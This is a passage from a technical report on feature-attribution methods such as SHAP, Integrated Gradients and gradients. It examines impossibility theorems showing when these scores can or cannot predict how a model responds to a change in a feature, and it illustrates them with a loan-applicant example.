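This formula does not use the input $x$. For the one-feature model $x^2$, whose slope runs from 0 to 2, it gives 2/3 at every input. Adding a constant $b$ to the model also adds $2b$ to every score. A method can therefore recover the coefficients of linear models and still give no information about the prediction being explained.

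The test also fails to separate methods that differ on harder models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound how much the scores from a method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity can differ from gradient times distance to the baseline. If features lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most $L_x d M/2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L_x$ measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model. When the curvature is small, the scores are close to this linear answer. For an image classifier with thousands of pixels, the bound is probably too loose to help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, by smoothing the edges. But as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at the edges grows without limit, and so does the bound.

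The best argument for the test is that it exposes faults that would be hard to recognize on a neural network. Garreau and von Luxburg ask how anyone could trust a method on a deep network if it fails to explain a linear model, and they want some "minimal proof of correctness" before people rely on it. In their own work, a coefficient vanishes when LIME uses five bins. This is obviously a fault when the true weight is known to be nonzero, but on a neural network the same zero would look like evidence that the feature is unimportant.

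Linear models also matter because a smooth model is close to linear in a small enough region. When Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to a nonlinear model of Boston house prices, LIME's coefficients roughly matched what their theory for linear models predicts from the model's slopes at that point. A method that mishandles linear models will therefore usually mishandle smooth nonlinear models too, at least for small changes in the input. It is much less clear what users can learn from a method that handles linear models correctly when the change is large enough to alter the slope.

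## Predicting how a nonlinear model responds to a change in one feature

Suppose the lender replaces its linear formula with a neural network, and an applicant asks whether her score would rise or fall if she saved a little more. Under the linear formula, she could answer this by dividing the contribution of savings by the difference between her savings and the average. With a network, extra savings may raise the score at one balance and lower it at another, so this division may no longer give the slope at her balance. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if a method satisfies completeness and the one-feature form of linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, no rule for interpreting its attributions can guarantee her a better answer than a guess made without them.

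### The task as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, a procedure for choosing between two claims on limited evidence. In the applicant's case, one claim is that the output rises as feature $j$ increases within a distance $\delta$ of its present value $x_j$, with the other features fixed, and the other is that it falls. Her evidence is the attribution $\phi$. She uses a rule $h(\phi)$, which can be as complicated as she likes, to set the probability that she answers "falls".

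Write $\mathcal{F}_{\uparrow}$ for the models whose output rises in the neighbourhood and $\mathcal{F}_{\downarrow}$ for those whose output falls. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\downarrow}} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\uparrow}} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr].$$

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of a correct answer on any falling model, and specificity is its lowest chance on any rising model. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. An applicant who ignores the attribution and answers "falls" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which sum to 1 for any $p$.

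Other questions can be put in the same form by changing the two sets of models. A developer might ask whether the feature has any effect in the neighbourhood, which matters when the feature is a watermark that the model should ignore. An applicant seeking recourse (advice on what to change) might ask whether the output is higher on average when the feature increases than when it decreases.

### The theorem and its proof

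The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline distribution must sometimes take feature $j$ outside the neighbourhood, which is almost always true when the baseline is the training data or a black image and the change of interest is small. Second, the class of models must be able to represent piecewise linear functions, as large enough ReLU networks can. Then for every complete and linear method and every rule $h$,

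$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 therefore has a specificity of at most 0.1, and a coin toss does as well as anything.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and reshapes it far away until the score takes any value one likes. A model with one feature $t$ is enough to see how. Let the input be $t = 0$, let the neighbourhood run from $-1$ to 1, and let the baseline be $-2$ or 2 with equal chance. Define

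$$r(t) = \max(0, |t| - 1),$$

which is zero throughout the neighbourhood and equals 1 at both baseline points. Adding a multiple of $r$ to a model changes nothing that the applicant asked about, but it changes the average output on the baseline. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the score, which has to be the output at the input minus that average.

| Model | Behaviour near the input | Output at the input | Average on the baseline | Score |
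|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t - 5r(t)$ | Rises | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| $-t - 5r(t)$ | Falls | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| $-5r(t)$ | Flat | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| $t + 5r(t)$ | Rises | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| $-t + 5r(t)$ | Falls | 0 | 5 | −5 |

A score of 5, $-5$ or zero can each come from a rising model, a falling model or one that ignores the feature locally. Knowing the prediction and the average output as well wouldn't help, because the three models with a score of 5 also have the same values for those. Any rule based on these numbers must therefore treat the three models the same way. If it answers "falls" with probability $q$ when the score is 5, it is right about the falling model with probability $q$ and about the rising one with probability $1 - q$, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

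Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Reshaping only the function of feature $j$ therefore leaves the other scores unchanged, so the full list of scores gives no more information about the change than feature $j$'s score does.

These are the same two axioms that fixed the loan applicant's contributions under the linear formula. For any sum of one-feature functions $f^{(j)}$, they give

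$$\phi_j = f^{(j)}(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[f^{(j)}(X_j)\bigr].$$

We can infer a linear model's slope from this difference because the slope is the same everywhere, so a distant baseline works as well as a near one. But the slope of a flexible model at $x_j$ may be unrelated to the difference.

Completeness alone is not enough for the proof when there are several features. Suppose a method gives every feature except the last its gradient, and gives the last feature whatever score makes the total correct. Nobody would recommend this method, but it is complete, and its scores for every feature but the last show which way the output moves for a tiny change. It breaks linearity, because the last feature's score depends on the other features' functions.

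### A negative score for a rising output

The models in the table have conveniently placed corners, but the score and the slope can have opposite signs even in a smooth model. Take $f(x) = 2x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline that is $\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$ with equal probability. The output is $2 - 1 = 1$. Over the baseline, $x^2$ averages 0.75 and $x$ averages 0, so the average output is $2(0.75) - 0 = 1.5$. The score is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, although the slope at $x = 1$ is $4 - 1 = 3$.

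Someone who lowered the feature slightly because its score is negative would reduce the output. At $x = 0.9$ the output is 0.72, down from 1, and it stays below 1 until the feature has fallen by 1.5. The negative score comes from the distant baseline point near $-0.87$, where the output is about 2.37. The score correctly measures the effect of replacing the feature with a random draw from the baseline, which would raise the output by half a unit on average, but it doesn't measure the effect of small changes.

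Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example to show that such errors need not be rare. They consider models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$. If the baseline has an average of zero, the score and the slope are

$$\phi = a\,(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]) - 1, \qquad f'(1) = na - 1,$$

and the score is negative while the slope is positive whenever

$$\frac{1}{n} < a < \frac{1}{1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]}.$$

For a model drawn at random from this family, the score has the wrong sign with a probability between a quarter and a half, where a half is no better than guessing.

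The exact probability of a wrong sign depends on the distribution of $a$. With $n = 2$ and the baseline above, the sign is wrong for $a$ between 0.5 and 4. If $a$ is uniform between 0 and 10, the sign is wrong 35% of the time. If $a$ is uniform between 0 and 100, it is wrong only 3.5% of the time, because $ax^2$ dominates in most of those models and makes both the score and the slope positive. The result shows that very simple, smooth models can produce frequent errors, but it doesn't provide an error rate for networks trained on real data.

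### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They retrained a neural network ten times on each dataset and used 20 test examples. They tested SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (which the paper calls LIME) on two end-tasks, recourse and the detection of spurious features. Both tasks are defined by how the network's output changes in a neighbourhood of the example.

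SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. All of the methods were near chance on images.

The difference on tabular data is what one would expect from methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input. But the success of a slope also depends on the size of the change. If the slope of the model varies by at most $M$ per unit, then a change of size $\delta$ moves the output in the direction that the slope indicates whenever

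$$|f'(x)| > \frac{M\delta}{2}.$$

In the example $2x^2 - x$, the slope is 3 and $M$ is 4, so the gradient gives the right direction for any change smaller than 1.5. If nothing limits $M$, the gradient can fail in the same way as SHAP. A model that rises for a hundredth of a unit and then falls can have the same gradient at the input as one that keeps rising, so in the worst case an applicant cannot use the gradient to predict the effect of a change of definite size either. Image classifiers may have this problem. Their slopes often vary a great deal between almost identical images, which would explain why methods that estimate slopes did no better there than the others.

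These experiments are quite small. If each example supplies one yes-or-no question, an accuracy of 50% measured on 20 examples has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Retraining the network ten times reduces this to about 3.5 points if the ten networks' answers are independent, but networks trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions. A method with modest ability could therefore score near chance in a single test. The pattern across eight datasets and two tasks is harder to dismiss, particularly since the slope-based methods did well in some of the same tests, and no method would have done well if the questions had been impossible or the measurements pure noise.

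There is also some evidence that attributions carry information about direction in practice. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran their GPT-2 Small experiments with a small neural network as well as the linear classifier. Most of the associations they measured between attributions and causal effects were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But attributions for individual texts, unlike the averaged ones, kept an advantage in predicting direction. The apparent advantage in predicting the size of an effect reflected how active a feature was. Attributions also did much better than chance at locating sentiment words that the researchers had inserted, but failed to locate deletions. These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't rule out scores that are informative about the models people actually train.

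Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that agreement between attribution methods did not track agreement with the causal effects. One possible reason is that, by the formula for $\phi_j$, all complete and linear methods with the same baseline must return the same scores on a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients will therefore agree on $2x^2 - x$ and both give the wrong sign, so an analyst learns nothing about the slope from their agreement.

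### Is the comparison fair to SHAP?

The theorem is a worst-case result. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all the models that fit a description, so a rule with a poor minimum might still be right about nearly every network that anyone trains, which is why the experiments matter. But a proof of completeness also covers every model in a class, so a supporter of SHAP who cites the axioms as a reason to trust it can hardly object that the counterexamples are unusual. Anyone who argues that SHAP works better on typical models has to say what distinguishes those models and show that the scores are reliable for them. For example, a restriction to simple models removes the second assumption, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) confirms that what SHAP values reveal depends on the class of functions.

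A second complaint seems to me stronger. The theorem's tasks are all local, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. A lender who has to itemise a score needs that comparison. On this view, the theorem shows only that comparing an input with a baseline does not also answer questions about how the model behaves near the input.

That is true, but people do use the scores to answer the local questions. A rejected applicant who sees a large negative score for savings will naturally conclude that she should save more, and a developer who sees a score near zero for a watermark will conclude that the classifier ignores it. Both inferences are valid for a linear model with a suitable baseline, but the theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not justify extending them to a network.

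### Which properties really are incompatible

The theorem rules out a guarantee that complete and linear methods will be useful on a local task. Some later papers wrongly describe it as showing a contradiction between the axioms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, summarises it as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". But SHAP satisfies both axioms for every model, and if no method could satisfy both, there would be no methods for the theorem to describe.

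Completeness conflicts with some other properties one might want. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that it contradicts a local version of the sensitivity axiom. For example, in the tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, small changes around an input of 2 don't affect the output. A local rule that unresponsive features score zero would therefore require a score of 0, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1.

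An earlier, broader result in Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) covers piecewise linear models, which include ReLU networks. Within one piece, the model is $w \cdot x + b$, and they proposed that an attribution should depend only on $w$, $b$ and the piece that contains the input. Under this property, which they call weak dependence, two inputs in the same piece should get the same attribution because the model applies the same linear formula to both.

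Weak dependence and completeness cannot both hold for all such models. With completeness as defined in this report, the reason is almost immediate. As the input moves within a piece, the output changes, so the sum of the scores has to change, but weak dependence requires every score to stay constant. Srinivas and Fleuret use a much looser definition, which requires only that some function recover the output from the attribution and the input. Their proof counts parameters. A linear piece in $D$ dimensions has $D$ weights and a constant, so $D + 1$ numbers, and an attribution has only $D$. Two different pieces must therefore share an attribution, and nobody could recover both outputs from it. (Strictly, this step needs the attribution to vary continuously with the parameters, since a discontinuous code can pack $D + 1$ real numbers into $D$. No practical method does anything like that.)

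They give an example for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| $(4, 4)$ | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

All three inputs lie in the region where $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$, yet $x_2$ scores higher at one input, the features tie at another, and $x_1$ scores higher at the last. Two thirds of the path from the baseline to $(1.5, 1.5)$ lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger slope, compared with a quarter of the path to $(4, 4)$. Because the scores depend on the slopes along the whole path, they are a poor guide to how the model responds to a change at the input itself.

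Srinivas and Fleuret respond by giving up the restriction to one score per feature. A ReLU network adds a constant, called a bias, at each of its neurons, and its output satisfies

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b,$$

where $b$ now collects all the biases. The gradients in the first term and the products in the second are constant within a linear piece, and together with the input they recover the output exactly. So this longer list of numbers has both properties. For image classifiers they also merge the list back into a single picture, called FullGrad, and this reintroduces the conflict.

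The best way to do the merging depended on the task. With absolute values, FullGrad did better than the other methods tested at identifying pixels that could be blacked out without changing an ImageNet classifier's output. Signed scores made those results worse, but they worked much better than absolute values for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, where absolute values worked badly. This makes sense, because you need to know whether a pixel counts for or against an 8 to delete the evidence for it, but not to find irrelevant pixels.

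Another impossibility result, from Caraker and colleagues, concerns retraining. When features are strongly correlated, models of nearly equal quality can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that reflects each model must then flip between training runs unless it declares a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which brings the rate of flips below 1% but leaves some features tied. They use "complete" to mean that a ranking orders every pair of features, so their result doesn't concern whether scores add up. It implies that a lender could report a different main factor for the same applicant after retraining the same model on the same data.

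### Changing the baseline or using more than one score

Each assumption of the theorem suggests a way to avoid its conclusion. One way is to keep the baseline close to the input, so that changes to the model far from the input don't affect the attributions. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed this under the name Neighbourhood Shapley values. The method fills in absent features from a reference population concentrated around the input. The paper reports that the resulting attributions are sparser, give insight into local behaviour and are more robust to classifiers designed to deceive an explanation method.

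Using a nearby baseline doesn't guarantee that the scores show the direction of change. For a linear model, the score is $w_j$ times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is centred on the input, that difference is zero and so is the score, however steep the slope. Otherwise, the score has the same sign as the slope when the average is below the input's value and the opposite sign when it is above.

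One can also look at how a feature's score changes as the feature varies. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that the whole curve of SHAP values is enough to answer all the tests in the impossibility paper, and that the negative results concern attempts to answer them from a single value. For $2x^2 - x$ with the baseline above, the SHAP value at $x = t$ is $2t^2 - t - 1.5$. It is $-0.5$ at $t = 1$ and $-0.18$ at $t = 1.1$, so it rises with the feature, as the output does.

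For a sum of one-feature functions this always works, because each curve is the feature's own function shifted by a constant. It can fail when features interact, and *InstaSHAP* identifies interactions as SHAP's true limitation. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(x_2 - 2)$ and $x_2$ is held at 3, the output is $x_1$, so raising $x_1$ raises the output. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ changes the output by $-2x_1$ if it enters before $x_2$ and by $x_1$ if it enters after. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of the two, $-x_1/2$, so its curve slopes downwards. Even an applicant who had the entire curve would wrongly predict that raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

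Many scores can at least show whether a model uses a feature, but SHAP values can fail to. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examined the common practice of dropping a feature when its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset is small. They constructed a model on data that lie on a ring, where one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point although the output clearly depends on it. This is possible because many of the combinations of values that SHAP feeds to the model fall off the ring, and the model's output there can be chosen so that the feature's contributions cancel.

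They then proved that the cancellation cannot happen everywhere. If a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take separately, then the model's output doesn't depend on that feature there. To prove this, they write the SHAP value as $A_i f - B_i f$, where $B_i f$ never depends on feature $i$, and show that $A_i f$ can equal $B_i f$ only if $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$ either. A related bound covers averages that are small but not zero. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The guarantee applies directly to KernelSHAP, even when KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly.

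This links attribution scores to a decision someone wants to make, and it holds for arbitrary interactions. But it only applies to the model as a whole. A model that uses a feature somewhere may still ignore it near a particular applicant, and a nonzero average doesn't show whether changing the feature would raise or lower any one applicant's prediction.

### Querying the model

The obvious way to find out how the output changes when savings increase is to increase savings and look at the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They prove that one can reliably answer local questions by evaluating the model repeatedly, as long as the output cannot change arbitrarily fast.

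Suppose the applicant could save up to 10 thousand dollars more, and suppose the network's score never changes by more than 2 points per thousand. She wants to find a change whose result is within 1 point of the best she could achieve. Any amount within 500 dollars of the best one will do. If the best amount lies well inside the range, these amounts cover a stretch of 1 thousand dollars, so a random query hits it with probability 1/10. In general the probability is

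$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $L$ is the greatest rate of change and $\delta$ is the length of the range. The chance of missing with $k$ queries is $0.9^k$, which drops below 5% at $k = 29$.

The formula assumes that the best amount is not at the edge of the range. If the score rises steadily with savings, the best amount is the full 10,000 dollars, half of the stretch falls outside the range, and she needs 59 queries. With one feature, she could do better by spacing her queries evenly instead of choosing them at random. If she queries ten evenly spaced amounts from 500 to 9,500 dollars, every amount in the range is within 500 dollars of a query, so at least one query is certain to be good enough.

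The number of queries needed grows with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features, which a computer can run quickly on a small network but which may take a lot of compute on a large one. The number also depends on the precision the user wants. Checking ten features one at a time takes 290 queries, at 29 each, while searching all combinations on a grid with ten values per feature takes ten billion.

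An applicant usually cannot query the lender's model, so the lender would have to do it for her. The limit $L$ on the rate of change is also needed, but it is seldom known for a neural network, and without it the queries could miss a narrow spike between two points. A correct answer about the model also doesn't ensure that the change is practical, or that it will still work after the lender retrains. Still, querying answers the question she asked, and running more queries shows how accurate the answer is. A lender that already has the network and knows which change she has in mind seems to have little reason to compute SHAP values to answer her.

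Querying is unattractive when there are thousands of components and many combinations to try, as there are inside a language model. An alternative is to train the attribution scores themselves to do well at a chosen task. Srinivas and Fleuret had remarked that if an unambiguous measure of a good explanation existed, the best strategy would be to optimise it directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains scores in this way for the internal parts of language models. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts as they are, and replaces the others with their values from a different input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour, as measured by a loss the user chooses.

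Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method, partly because it learns an ordering, which stays the same if every score shifts by a constant, so the scores need not satisfy completeness. Their more important reason is that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. In support of this, the scores after a single training step are on average equivalent to a version of Integrated Gradients, and everything the method learns afterwards comes from the task. However, how well this works depends on the chosen loss. Scores trained to show which parts can be replaced together without disturbing the output need not show what happens when someone increases one part slightly.

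All of these alternatives require a precise question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the impossibility theorem assumes a fixed task, and examines how to fix one when the model generates text. A loan applicant can name the feature, the size of the change and the output she cares about. For a paragraph of generated text, someone first has to decide which words to explain and what the model might have written instead.

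## How simple a model must be for an attribution to be informative

An attribution can fail on one question and still help with another, so failures on particular tasks don't prove that it is useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask only whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's predictions at other inputs beyond what the explained prediction already reveals. Gradients and SHAP fail even this test unless the user already knows that the model is simple. They first posted the paper in August 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* and revised it in November 2026 under the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

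### Ruling out models

The definition starts from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that a user considers possible in advance, for example all decision trees of depth three. A decision tree sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions, such as whether savings are at least 18,000 dollars, and gives the same output to all inputs that end up in the same leaf. Its depth is the largest number of questions on the way to a leaf.

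When the user learns the prediction at $x_0$, the models that remain possible are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

When she also receives the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, they shrink to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

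An explanation is informative if, for a random sample of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, there is a positive probability that some model $g$ in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ produces a pattern of predictions $(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n))$ that no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ produces. A method is informative for $\mathcal{F}$ if this holds for every model in $\mathcal{F}$ and almost every input once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if this fails for every model, almost every input and every sample size.

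Gradients on decision trees show why the stronger condition is necessary. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero except at a threshold, where it may not exist. If an applicant has savings of 18 and the gradient there is zero, the user can rule out trees whose output jumps at exactly 18, so the explanation is non-trivial. But if the closest savings below 18 in the sample are 17.5, moving such a tree's threshold from 18 to 17.8 makes the gradient at 18 zero without changing the prediction for the applicant or anyone in the sample. The same change is possible for any random sample from continuous data, so the gradient is uninformative.

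Too much prior knowledge can also make an attribution uninformative. If the user already knows that the model is linear and that every weight is 1, she learns nothing from the gradient because she could have written it down herself.

### Gradients and tiny wiggles

For linear models in general, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, since the gradient and one prediction determine the whole model. This breaks down if the model only has to stay within some tiny distance of a linear one. For example,

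$$f(t) = t - 0.002\sin(1000t)$$

never differs from $t$ by more than 0.002, but its slope at zero is $-1$ instead of 1. Someone could change the wiggle near $x_0$ to produce almost any gradient there without affecting the predictions for a sample of other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative for such models, and also for the set of all differentiable functions and the set of all polynomials.

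Limiting the size of the slope does not solve the problem. If a lender guarantees that its score never changes by more than 10 points per thousand dollars, the slope could still switch from 4 to $-10$ within a dollar. The lender also has to limit how fast the slope changes. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2,$$

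and gradients become informative. Suppose the slope for savings is 4 at the applicant's balance and $\beta$ is 0.5. Without the gradient, she knows only that another 4 thousand dollars would change her score by something between $-40$ and 40 points. With it, she can narrow the change to between 12 and 20 points. Polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients satisfy such a limit automatically, so gradients are informative for them.

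The lender doesn't have to guarantee this for the whole model. Günther and colleagues also consider explanations that give the gradient, a radius, and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. These explanations are informative for all models with bounded, continuous gradients, because they give the applicant the missing assumption.

### SHAP on decision trees

The version of SHAP that averages out absent features is informative for trees with a known limit on depth. Without such a limit, it is fully uninformative, even though it depends on the model's output at many distant inputs and so might be expected to reveal more than a gradient.

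The applicant with savings of 18 and debt of 40 shows why depth matters. Her SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one of her exact values. If the features vary continuously, a random sample contains no such people. A deep enough tree can then change its predictions for the sample freely without changing her SHAP values, by putting each sampled person in a tiny leaf, giving that leaf any output, and adjusting outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same. Real applicants do share values, especially for features such as the number of credit cards, and the proof does not cover that case.

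A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. In the proof of the positive result, the predictions for the sample alternate so often that a tree needs every leaf to reproduce them, which leaves no thresholds free to adjust its average output. The user can recover the true average from the SHAP values because of completeness, and can rule out the tree if its average is different.

This is a real but modest use for completeness. The proof uses only the sum of the scores, so a lender that reported its average output and no scores would pass the same test. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that the division of credit among features is informative.

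### Exact scores for an additive model

SHAP recovers the components of a generalised additive model (a sum of one-feature functions), apart from a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that this holds even if the features are strongly dependent, provided SHAP averages out absent features. They also trained an additive model on a US census dataset and ran the standard KernelSHAP software on it. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the component's curve, a step function.

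Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is fully uninformative for additive models if the components can be trees of any depth. Suppose the lender's model is

$$f(x) = 60 + s(x_1) + d(x_2),$$

where the curves $s$ for savings and $d$ for debt both average zero. The applicant scores 52 and receives SHAP values of 12 for savings and $-20$ for debt. These are the exact values of $s(18)$ and $d(40)$.

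If $s$ were a straight line, the applicant could work out the score of someone with savings of 19 and the same debt. The line passes through zero at the average savings of 15 and through 12 at 18, so it reaches 16 at 19, and the score would be 56. But a flexible curve could drop to $-30$ near 19, which would make the score 10. If 1% of people have savings close to 19 and another 1% close to 18, raising the curve by about 0.47 for everyone else keeps its average at zero. The applicant's prediction and both of her SHAP values are the same for the line and the curve.

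So SHAP can recover a component's exact value at one input without telling us its value at another. If the applicant asks how the lender arrived at 52, 12 points for savings and $-20$ for debt is a correct answer. It would mislead her only if she treated it as information about a different balance.

Collecting more explanations does not remove the problem in principle. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explained inputs, except that overlapping anchors (rules discussed below) can sometimes combine to give more information. An analyst who sees a thousand SHAP values along a smooth curve would reasonably expect the next one to lie there too, but only by assuming that the curve doesn't jump between the points. That assumption is the kind of prior knowledge that the theorem shows she needs.

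### Two features that always agree

SHAP can also be uninformative for a very simple model if the data cover only part of the input space. In one example, two features between 0 and 1 are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The model is constant on each cell of a known grid, and its average output is set to zero because SHAP would otherwise reveal the average and be informative for that reason alone.

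Suppose a lender records each person's income twice, as high or low, and the two records always agree. Half the people have high incomes. One model uses only the first record and another uses only the second, and both output 1 for a high income and $-1$ for a low one. For a person with a high income, the first model's SHAP values are $(1, 0)$ and the second model's are $(0, 1)$, although the models give the same output for every real person. The SHAP values differ because SHAP also runs each model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a high first record and a low second record, where the two models disagree.

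By the definition, these scores are uninformative because they are consistent with every pattern of predictions on real data. An auditor might still find them informative if the lender is not allowed to use the first record, because scores of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ distinguish a model that breaks this rule from one that doesn't.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues apply the same definition to anchors and counterfactuals, two kinds of explanation that are not attributions. An anchor is a rule that describes a region around the input, reported with its precision, which is the share of cases in the region that get the same decision as the input. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision. They call a counterfactual strong if it is the closest such input and weak if it may not be. Practical search methods usually find weak ones because they rely on shortcuts.

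| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; linear functions with tiny wiggles | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
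| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited rate of change |
| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative however complicated the model is, because they guarantee its decision throughout a region. If a strong counterfactual is at a distance of 5, for example, all closer inputs get the same decision as the original input. The question in the paper's new title is therefore fairer than the old claim that only simple functions have informative explanations.

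### Who can certify that a model is simple?

The lender can read the depth of a single tree from the model. But lenders often use sums of many trees, and a sum of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree of depth up to 600. A depth limit of 600 satisfies the theorem, but the proof would then need a sample that fills $2^{600}$ leaves, so the guarantee has no practical value.

Neural networks are harder to certify. Even finding the greatest rate at which a ReLU network's output can change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large network. *ExLipBaB* (2026) gives an exact algorithm that still provides guaranteed upper and lower bounds if stopped early. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper bounds for a chosen region, which are much tighter than bounds for the whole input space. But these bounds limit the slope, and for gradients to be informative, the lender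 must also limit how fast the slope changes. A ReLU network has no such limit across its edges, where the slope jumps.

For smooth networks, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes guaranteed limits on how fast the slope changes, though it leaves tightening them to future work. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also bounds how fast the curvature changes. A certificate is therefore possible, but a loose one may be of little use. If the lender could certify only $\beta = 50$ instead of 0.5, a slope of 4 would guarantee the direction of change only for amounts below 160 dollars, yet the gradient would still count as informative.

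Applicants cannot check such claims by pooling their decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied explanations that consist of a region and a simple classifier meant to imitate the model there. They proved that an auditor who sees only decisions and explanations needs a sample whose size is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people in the smallest region. That share can be tiny. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, which is less than one case in a billion with 20 features. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP specifies neither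 a region nor a classifier to check.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need access to the model. Anyone with that access could query the model instead, so a certificate is most useful to an applicant who may want to consider several changes but will get only one answer from the lender.

### Weak guarantees and useful hints

Günther and colleagues criticize the use of local explanations in auditing, regulation and high-risk settings. In the 2025 version, they found it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. They exempt exploration and debugging, which seems right because a developer who gets a misleading score can check it against the model and lose only some time, while a rejected applicant usually can't check it.

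They regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It is certainly not sufficient, since it requires only that predictions be "somehow" restricted, on samples that may be extremely rare, even if nobody can work out what the restriction is. They defend this generality by arguing that it makes their negative results stronger, because an uninformative explanation doesn't restrict the patterns of predictions in any way, whatever the user hoped to learn.

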